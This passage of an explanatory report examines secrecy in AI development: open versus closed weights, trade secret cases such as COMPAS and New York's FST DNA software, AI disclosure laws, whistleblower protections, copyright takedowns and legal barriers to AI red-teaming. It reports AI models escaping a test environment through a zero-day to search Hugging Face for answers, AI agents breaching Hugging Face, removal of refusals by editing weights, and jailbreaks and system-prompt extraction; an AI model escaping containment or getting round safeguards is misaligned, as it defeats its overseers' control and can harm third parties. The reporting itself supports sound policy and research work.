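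Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro did little to limit what the public can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so an attacker could use that instead. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November under a licence that allows users to modify and retrain them. Someone could try to teach the model what Moonshot left out, though retraining a model this large takes far more equipment than editing a small model's weights to remove its refusals.

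### The case for keeping weights secret

Closed-source companies have a stronger argument for keeping dangerous models secret than for keeping ordinary software secret. People can repair the flaws exposed by publishing a program, but no one can take back the abilities that a dangerous model gives people once it is published. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly for this reason.

Kerckhoffs' principle doesn't settle whether a model's weights should be secret, because weights are more like a key than like a cipher's design. They are compact, and a company has to hide them. K3.1 Pro's weights would take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on one large hard drive. But a company can't fix a theft by changing the weights, as it could with a key, because the thief still has a working model.

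A closed model is protected only as long as the company can keep its weights from leaking. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted them on the internet. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It says that companies would need to invest much more over several years to stop the most capable governments. Closed weights might therefore be safe from ordinary criminals but not from a foreign intelligence service, which could use a stolen model in secret.

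In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He judged the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good, but worried that in the long term it would increase competition and leave companies less time for safety work. A company that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend six months making a powerful new system safe and still finish first. If it has published its methods and its rivals are only two months behind, any company that pauses for six months will fall behind, so the winner will probably be one that didn't pause.

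Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. It reduces the chance that one small group will control the most powerful systems, and it lets outsiders do safety research on up-to-date technology. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals looked good on almost any view, while openness about code, science and possibly capabilities might make the race to develop AI closer. Much depends on how one weighs people alive now, who would benefit from faster progress, against future generations, for whom avoiding a catastrophe matters far more.

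This argument depends on secrecy preserving a lead, and it isn't clear that it does. American companies kept the weights of their best models closed, yet Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. That is only one benchmark, and Moonshot chose to advertise it. Still, the company Bostrom describes, with a year to spare, may not exist. In that case, closing the weights would still limit misuse but would do less to provide time for safety work.

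### What open weights are good for

Much of what outsiders know about these problems comes from open models. Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal pattern just by chatting with a model, and Kaneko needed the weights of four models to test the theory about backdoors. Mazin Gilbert, who heads the Agentic AI Foundation, says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that visible flaws in open models can be fixed. This is true only of the software around a model and of copies whose owners want to retrain them.

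The best-known defensive use of AI came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A malicious dataset ran code on the company's servers, and the agents then collected passwords and moved through its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's AI-based monitoring detected the attack. To work out what had happened, staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and they first tried leading closed models over the internet. The requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

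The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, where nobody else could switch it off. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending any stolen passwords outside the organization. GLM-5.2 wasn't particularly strong at hacking, since the government testers rated it below Kimi K3, but it was good enough for the job.

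The attackers in the Hugging Face breach were closed models. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and another model on hacking tasks with their safeguards turned off. The models escaped the test environment through a zero-day vulnerability and searched Hugging Face for the answers. Keeping weights secret stops strangers from misusing a model, but in this case it did not protect against the developer's own mistake.

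Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, cited the incident when it launched an alliance to promote open models for defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that harmless open models are a public good, but that openness may help attackers more than defenders in some cases, and that rigorous testing before release should determine when it does. Hugging Face said the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. Closed companies could meet part of that need by approving investigators in advance. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already run such programmes for their best hacking models. However, investigators would still have to send the stolen passwords to another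 company's servers.

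## Trade secrets, confidentiality agreements and the right to see code

Pistono and Yampolskiy's second claim is that the law shields risky AI work from view. Of the rules they list, trade secret law comes closest to doing so, because it protects information only while the owner keeps it secret. Patent law normally requires inventors to publish their inventions, and copyright protects a published program as fully as a secret one.

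### What counts as a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) requires that the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and that the information is valuable because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Formulas, methods, programs and codes can qualify. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has nearly the same test, but the information must not be generally known, or readily accessible, to people who normally work with that kind of information.

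An AI company's training code, data mixture, weights and unpublished test results could all qualify as trade secrets. The company doesn't have to register them or pay a fee, and no official checks the claim unless a dispute arises. Patents usually expire after 20 years, but a trade secret lasts for as long as the owner can keep it. Publication permanently ends the protection, so a company that publishes how it cleaned its training data can't later sue a rival for using the same method.

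Because trade secret law requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep their information secret, they have a reason to restrict even harmless information. If a company lets outsiders read its code without a confidentiality agreement, a future defendant can argue that the code was never secret. Companies therefore tend to require an agreement before an outsider sees anything, and the agreement usually limits what the outsider may publish.

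Trade secret law forbids only some ways of learning a secret, such as theft, bribery and breaking a promise of confidentiality. American and European law both allow independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart or testing it to learn how it works. A rival that discovers the same training method through its own experiments is not liable. Someone who buys a police radio and extracts its ciphers, as Meijer and colleagues did, is in a much better legal position than an engineer who signs ETSI's confidentiality agreement and then publishes the ciphers.

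Reverse engineering is less useful against a closed model because the weights stay on the company's servers. The European rule also protects only people who have no valid legal duty to refrain from reverse engineering, so a company can use a contract to prohibit some of what trade secret law would otherwise allow.

Publishing a trade secret by accident doesn't end all its protection at once. When Anthropic published Claude Code's source by mistake, anyone who knew about the mistake and used the secrets in the code risked liability under American trade secret law. But copies spread so widely that much of the code soon became general knowledge, which that law doesn't protect.

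### COMPAS and the argument against a privilege

The best-known American case about secret software, *State v. Loomis*, concerned COMPAS, Northpointe's program for estimating how likely an offender is to commit another crime. After a drive-by shooting in the Wisconsin city of La Crosse, Eric Loomis entered guilty pleas on two charges, and COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores among other reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026, *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*).

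Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores without knowing how the program weighed each factor and whom it compared him with. Northpointe treated that information as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he could check the 21 facts about his criminal history that went into the program, see the resulting scores and read the company's public guide. The court cited a New York study as evidence that COMPAS worked, but acknowledged that nobody had finished testing it on people in Wisconsin. It required every sentencing report that uses COMPAS to carry a warning about the unfinished testing and the company's secrecy, but did not order Northpointe to disclose the information.

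The warning that judges should be careful gave defendants nothing new to use in their arguments. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole after COMPAS rated him high risk. He found that an official had answered one question about him wrongly, but he couldn't show that the mistake had mattered because he didn't know how much that answer counted.

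Wexler's article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. A privilege is a right to withhold relevant evidence, such as conversations between a client and a lawyer. The article argues that a trade secret privilege has little basis in legal history and protects companies more than trade secret law does. In lawsuits between businesses, direct competitors regularly hand over secrets under a protective order, which forbids the other side to use or share them outside the case. A criminal defendant is much less likely to compete with the software's developer, and may go to prison if denied the evidence.

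People sometimes break protective orders, and a company can't recover a secret once it is public. A judge can reduce that risk by limiting who sees the code and punishing leaks. A privilege to withhold the code removes the company's risk but makes the defendant bear all the risk of an undetected error.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's crime laboratory developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret DNA that several people had left on one object, such as a gun. The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and early 2017. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory refused for more than five years to let defence experts examine the program, even under a protective order. The laboratory said that the code was proprietary, although it was a city agency and not a company.

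FST looked at 15 places in the genome where people's DNA varies. At each place, it divided the probability of the laboratory's results if the suspect had contributed DNA by their probability if he hadn't. A ratio above 1 counted against the suspect and one below 1 in his favour. FST multiplied the 15 ratios to get an overall figure.

In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, became the first judge to order the laboratory to give its code to the defence, but she barred the defence from sharing what it learned. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the defendant, Kevin Johnson, faced a gun charge after police found two pistols. FST had produced a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other.

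The defence experts, including the computer scientist Nathaniel Adams, reran samples that the laboratory had used to show that FST worked. For a sample from a pen, their ratio differed from the one the laboratory had reported. They traced the difference to a function the laboratory had never disclosed. At each place in the genome, the function added up the frequencies of the DNA variants found in the sample. If the total was 97% or more in any of four population groups, FST ignored that place without telling the user.

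A place in the DNA where nearly anyone would fit the sample can still help show that a suspect didn't contribute to it. If he has one of the rare variants missing from the sample there, ignoring that place discards evidence in his favor.

The laboratory had changed FST in 2011, soon after it began using the program, when staff found a fault in the mathematics. They did a "performance check" on the new version but did not repeat the full validation study or inform the state commission that had approved FST. A laboratory official later said that the commission didn't need to know because the change hadn't affected the method. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the laboratory meant to harm defendants.

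ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, persuaded Caproni to lift the protective order in October 2017 and then published the code. This let Matthews and colleagues run FST with the function switched on and off. The function affected 104 of the 439 DNA mixtures in the laboratory's own validation study. They also compared 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, a total of 28,000 comparisons.

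Their figures support only a mild version of their conclusion that the function skewed results towards implicating innocent people. FST wrongly implicated someone 23 times whether the function was on or off. The function did make the false matches look stronger, with nine counting as at least "moderate" evidence when it was on, compared with five when it was off.

Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022), who developed the rival DNA program STRmix, call the function undesirable in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* but think its effect was small. In the pen sample that exposed the problem, FST ignored three DNA locations with ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. These multiply to about 2.2, so leaving them out made the evidence against the person look less than half as strong as it should have.

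Buckleton and colleagues also argue that testing is much better than reading code at finding errors. They list 18 errors in DNA programs, all found by testing or using the software. One was in EuroForMix, whose source code is public, and they struggled to see the error even after its developer pointed them to the right lines. However, the list covers only errors they knew about, mostly in their own program, and outsiders have rarely had a chance to read closed DNA software.

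In the FST case, the defence experts needed a working copy of the software to discover that something was wrong and the source code to find out why. The laboratory had refused to provide either. The case is good evidence that secrecy can hide a consequential change from the people who are supposed to approve it. It is weaker evidence that the hidden code led to innocent people being convicted, as critics feared.

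### State v. Pickett and later disputes

FST soon influenced a case about TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program from Cybergenetics. New Jersey prosecutors had used TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a ski mask and two handguns. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the source code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, without electronic devices and taking only handwritten notes. The agreement would have imposed an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach and required $3 million of insurance.

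In February 2021 an appeals court rejected these terms because they made meaningful review impossible. It noted that Cybergenetics' founder, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that supported TrueAllele, and that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited. The court also cited FST, whose validation study had missed a problem in the code. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," the court wrote in its opinion, published by New Jersey Courts, and it recommended a protective order instead.

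Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code* reports that the court also suggested penalties for leaks to make such an order effective, including suspending a lawyer's licence and prosecuting the person for contempt of court. The defence experts began their review with pen and paper and later won an electronic copy that they could run, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

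Most judges have refused to order disclosure. Cen and colleagues examined 24 proceedings in which defendants sought TrueAllele's code, and courts refused in 21. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court decided that the defence expert already understood the method from patents and published articles. But a published description of a method doesn't show whether the program follows it, and FST's code departed from its published method.

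Courts may also be reassured by the tests that crime laboratories run before using such software. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five public reports of these tests. All five could count as complying with the American standard for DNA software, yet they left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. The laboratories also avoided calling errors failures and didn't use them to set limits on when to trust the software.

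Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which a court asks a person to show why access is necessary, and the person needs access to show it. Pickett's lawyers avoided this problem because another court had already ordered the release of a similar program's code. If Caproni had refused to release FST's code, the lawyers' argument would have been much weaker.

Civil courts have sometimes been more willing to order disclosure. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud with no human involved in the decisions. State auditors later reviewed more than 22,000 of its fraud findings and judged that 93% involved no fraud. When some of the people affected sued the contractors behind MiDAS, the companies claimed that its decision rules were trade secrets, but the court ordered them to produce the rules.

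Getting access to a secret through a lawsuit can still be slow and expensive. In its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* had to search the company's training data on two computers that OpenAI controlled. The newspaper said it had spent more than 150 hours searching when its programs and results on one of the computers were deleted. Each side blamed the other for the deletion.

### Trade secrets in AI laws

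Court orders usually come after someone has suffered harm and can afford to sue. Legislators have begun to require AI companies to publish some information even when no one has sued, and their laws treat trade secrets in different ways.

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data and whether it contains personal information. The law exempts systems made only for security, aircraft operation or national defence, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries.

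Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law on 29 December 2025, and posted a limited summary of its training data the next day. It argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It said that forced disclosure would take its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. It also argued that the law violated its right to free speech and was too vague.

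On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the lawsuit continues. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But xAI had made general statements about the industry and hadn't said what was distinctive about its own datasets or how it cleaned them, so he couldn't tell whether the law would destroy a secret.

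On free speech, Bernal treated the summaries as information that helps customers choose between products, which the government has more freedom to require. But Bernal also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no decision as of 28 November, which leaves Bernal's order as the latest ruling.

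AB 2013 may not reveal much even if it survives. LawAI points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be and has no enforcement provision of its own. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that researchers who support the law told the court that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material or answers to the tests used to evaluate a model. A high-level summary that names a collection of web pages wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents inside it.

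California's other main AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact these documents to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

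That is a reasonable compromise if somebody checks the redactions. A reader can see that a company removed a test result but can't judge whether a rival could have used it. Under the law, the company first decides what to redact, even though a bad result would embarrass it. The state attorney general can sue over violations, and the five-year rule should preserve the evidence.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template asks for general descriptions of the data and a list of the most heavily used websites. For large companies, that list covers the top 10% of websites by amount of text collected. The summary gives outsiders a starting point for investigating what a model was trained on, without revealing exactly how the company selected and mixed its data.

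Article 78 of the Act requires regulators, and everyone else who helps enforce it, to protect the confidential information they receive, including source code. The EU can therefore still use its powers to demand access, but secrecy restricts what the public learns afterwards. Article 78 makes an exception where the trade secrets directive permits disclosure, such as when a person reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

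### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements can also limit what governments demand. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each country from demanding source code, or algorithms expressed in it, from another member's companies as a condition of importing, selling or using their software. Software companies wanted such rules because they feared that governments, particularly China's, would demand their code in return for market access and pass it to local competitors.

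The agreement makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case if they guard against leaks. Canada could therefore examine the code of an American AI company that it suspected of breaking the law. It would find it harder to defend a rule requiring every foreign developer to submit its code before release, though it could invoke the agreement's general exceptions for matters such as health and security.

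An earlier clause in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Australia and Britain, is narrower in that it covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. But it has no explicit exception for regulators' investigations.

These clauses protect foreign companies, so they don't stop Washington from demanding code from American developers. China has joined neither agreement. Negotiators also wrote the clauses with ordinary programs in mind, and it is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code. In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting such a clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies. The 2024 text from those talks has no source-code clause.

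### What employees may reveal

Employees often know about a problem long before a court or regulator asks. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* explains that even facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets. Companies usually add a confidentiality agreement, which can cover information that wouldn't qualify as a trade secret. Some also use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid former employees to criticise the company, even on the basis of public information.

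In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't even mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

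Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the provision on shares and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from their non-disparagement promises unless those promises were mutual. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

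The Defend Trade Secrets Act already protected some disclosures. An employee can reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An employee can also include the secret in a sealed court filing. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they can't claim extra damages and legal fees from the employee.

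This doesn't help someone who wants to warn a journalist, or who is worried about something dangerous but legal. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made that complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that employees should still protect trade secrets.

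SB 53 meets some of these demands. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing or silencing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, not to the press. An engineer on another team who finds the same danger would have to rely on more general laws.

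European protection covers more people than SB 53. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act, and they protect contractors as well as employees. A whistleblower can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. Unlike SB 53, these rules mainly concern breaches of the law. In both places, employees may find it hard to know in advance whether a court will agree that their concern qualified.

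### The developers' case

AI companies have good commercial reasons for secrecy, even when they have no dangers to hide. Much of the cost of developing a model goes into experiments that fail. A company that publishes which data and settings worked lets its rivals skip those experiments and gets nothing in return. xAI called AB 2013 a law that "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Anthropic redacted evidence from a November 2026 report by the evaluation group METR for a similar reason, saying that publication could accelerate other developers.

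Theft of AI trade secrets is a real risk. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets after he copied files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Anyone who receives a secret can leak it or be targeted by hackers. The FST case gives companies another reason to worry, because a judge promised confidentiality and then unsealed everything a year later. However, the program's owner was a public agency that had stopped using it and didn't oppose the unsealing.

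Weaker protection might also discourage investment. The economist Ivan Png found in 2017 that when American states strengthened their trade secret laws, larger companies and those in high-technology industries spent more on research. This finding supports laws against theft, but it is much weaker evidence on whether companies would cut spending if a court-appointed expert or a regulator could read their code in confidence.

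California's experience also suggests that companies will invest heavily without complete control over what they know. The state has long refused to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so engineers can take their general skills and experience from one AI company to the next. California still has many of the world's leading AI developers. Moonshot AI gives up more control by publishing its model weights, though it keeps its training data secret and may have other reasons for giving the model away.

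The developers' argument is therefore much stronger against publishing secrets than against showing them to a few people under enforceable rules. Cen and colleagues suggest that a court should ask what the person needs to prove, then look for a way to provide that evidence with less risk to the company. A developer that won't release its code might allow supervised tests and hand over internal results. In the FST case, supervised testing could have revealed the discrepancy in the pen sample, but the defence would still have needed the code to find its cause.

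## Copyright, contract terms and outside testing

A company can protect its methods as trade secrets and the text of its programs by copyright. Pistono and Yampolskiy were right that copyright doesn't force a developer to reveal anything. For outside testers, though, contracts usually matter more.

### Registering code without showing it

Copyright begins when a programmer writes the code. An American company must register a program with the U.S. Copyright Office before it can sue over copying, and registration requires a sample of the code. The sample is normally the first and last 25 pages of source code, according to the office's *Copyright Registration for Computer Programs*. An owner with trade secrets may black them out, as long as more remains visible than hidden and the visible part includes a fair amount of original code. The owner can instead send 20 pages of source code with nothing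 blacked out, or 50 pages of the binary and 10 of source code.

Even an uncensored sample reveals very little of a large program. Anthropic's Claude Code has about 512,000 lines. At 50 lines to a page, the usual 50-page sample would be about 0.5% of the program, and the 20-page version about 0.2%. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ML 399*, an older notice, more than 90% of applicants sent the full 50 pages with nothing hidden, despite worries about trade secrets. The Office checks whether the sample contains text that copyright can protect, not whether the program is safe.

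Copyright does little to stop a researcher from studying a program she already has, though it is much better at stopping people from passing the code on. Taking a binary apart involves copying it, but in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) an American appeals court accepted such copying as fair use because Accolade, a games company, needed it to make cartridges that worked with Sega's console.

### Takedowns after the Claude Code leak

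The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 lets copyright owners get a copy removed from the internet quickly by sending a notice to the website that hosts it. No judge reviews the notice first. If the website removes the copy promptly, it can't be liable for damages over its user's copying. A user who thinks the notice is wrong can object, and the website restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

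Anthropic used this procedure after it accidentally published Claude Code's source code in March 2026. Many of the copies were on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* requires copyright owners to investigate and name each fork (a user's copy of somebody else's project) they want removed, since forks often differ from the original. But here the original and its forks formed a network of more than 100 repositories (stored projects), and Anthropic said that most of the forks infringed as much as the original did. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub therefore disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories.

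Some of the affected developers had never copied the leaked code and had only forked Anthropic's own public repository of examples and documentation. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the takedowns of these forks were unintentional. According to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026), Anthropic cut its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could restore the rest, more than 98% of those it had disabled.

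Jenkins reports that GitHub received 2,661 takedown notices in 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider is liable for its users' copying only if it meant to contribute to the copying, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). Websites may therefore have less reason to remove material too readily, though the notice procedure hasn't changed.

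The takedowns could not stop people from using what they had learned. Within a day, the developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language. The rewrite, Claw-Code, collected about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still online a month later. To avoid copyright claims, companies that want to imitate a program usually have one team describe what it does and a second team, which has never seen the code, write a new one. An AI that reads the original and writes the replacement does both jobs, and no court has decided whether the new program counts as a copy.

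A researcher who finds a flaw in leaked code can describe it in her own words, and a takedown notice can't remove her description. But other people will find it harder to check her work because she can't safely give them the code.

### Code that an AI wrote

Anthropic could send takedown notices only for code in which it owns copyright, and its claim to much of Claude Code is uncertain. By some reports, programmers wrote about 90% of Claude Code with Claude Code. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the only author of a picture, so the court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute when using an AI as a tool.

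The Copyright Office's position is that copyright doesn't cover material whose expression the AI determined, and that prompts alone don't normally give a person enough control over that expression. A person can still own the copyright in her edits, or in her creative arrangement of the AI's output. An engineer who plans a program's structure and rewrites parts of the output probably owns the copyright in some of the program, but perhaps not in the functions she accepted unchanged.

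In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a claim by programmers that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had stripped their names from their code. National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing* explains that the judges saw Copilot as learning from existing code and creating new works. The judges did not decide who owns those works.

If courts refuse copyright protection for AI-written code, companies will probably keep more of it secret. Trade secret law doesn't require a human author, and a company that couldn't stop rivals from copying its published code would have a stronger reason not to publish it.

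### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a radio's software. The ban can apply to people who have no interest in piracy. In 2001 the recording industry warned Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that he could face legal action over a paper on breaking its music protection. He withdrew the paper from one conference and presented it at another only after going to court.

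The DMCA's ban on circumventing access controls has permanent exemptions for encryption research and security testing, though security testers need the permission of the computer's owner or operator. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The test, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), is whether the ban is harming lawful uses of a type of work or is likely to within three years.

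The Librarian first adopted a broad exemption for security research in 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency had opposed exemptions for car software that summer, about two months before Volkswagen's hidden emissions software became public. The current exemption covers good-faith research on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner or operator has agreed. So it would protect someone who decrypts an agent program on her own laptop, but not someone who breaks into the company's servers to look at the model.

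The exemption also covers only the act of breaking the lock. A separate part of section 1201 forbids distributing tools made for that purpose, and the Librarian cannot grant exceptions to it. A researcher may lawfully decrypt her own radio's software and still take a legal risk by publishing the program she used.

### The 2024 decision on AI research

Jonathan Weiss, the founder of an IT consulting firm, asked the Copyright Office to exempt research on bias in generative AI. Supporters, including the bug-reporting company HackerOne and a group of academics, wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs too. FedScoop's *Senate Democrat pushes for expansion to copyright act* reports that the Justice Department's computer crime section also backed protection for such research. Senator Mark Warner preferred widening the existing security exemption.

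The Register recommended refusal in October 2024, and the Librarian agreed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) calls the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but finds that testers of online models don't break locks in the sense of section 1201. It considers three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A password system is a lock, and hacking it would be illegal. But someone who opens a second account after a ban enters a valid password, and most courts that have considered the question don't treat the misuse of a valid password as breaking a lock.
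- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A program that waits longer between requests is obeying the limit.
- **Safeguards.** Filters, system prompts and training to refuse do not ask the user for a key or code. Testers get past them with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to draw out a forbidden answer, for example by hiding a question about malicious software in a role-play. The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

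The Register concluded that the companies' control of their own servers was the real obstacle. One research team limited its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. The image generator Midjourney twice banned the artist Reid Southen, who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, without a refund, and an exemption from section 1201 would not have restored his accounts.

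The Register also worried that granting the exemption would imply that similar research not covered by an exemption was illegal. She had strong reservations about authorising people to use other companies' servers without permission, partly because running a large model costs money.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on exemptions, agreed with the Register on accounts and rate limits but not on every jailbreak. It thought that a prompt that makes a model reveal its hidden system prompt does bypass a technical control, because the developer trained the model to withhold that text. This argument is reasonable, since a person often writes the system prompt and copyright may cover it. The Register answered that the evidence before her did not show jailbreaks bypassing any technical control.

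IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the Office's Suzy Wilson, who said the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Office's opinion is thus that researchers' usual methods don't need an exemption, though a court could disagree.

The Register invited them to return in the next round if they could show that section 1201 actually hindered them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the new proposals into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. The Register intends to renew every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should last until October 2030.

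### What testers agree to

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts terms of service that commonly forbid reverse-engineering the model, getting around its safeguards or using its answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, forbids jailbreaking without the company's prior authorisation. A safety researcher may need to jailbreak a model to test it, because a model that refuses a plainly worded request may still comply with a determined attacker.

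A company can sue a user for breaking its terms, but closing the account is cheaper and takes effect immediately. Losing the account can also disrupt unrelated work, since a researcher may use it for all her projects. The academics told the Copyright Office that this risk alone might deter people from testing. They also said that companies sometimes change a model during a study without notice, or stop providing the numerical scores behind its answers.

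These restrictions affect which models get tested. In work quoted by the Register, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues found that independent researchers had concentrated on Meta's open-weight models because they could run them on their own computers without risking a ban. This creates a bad incentive for developers, since releasing a model's weights invites tests that a closed rival can block.

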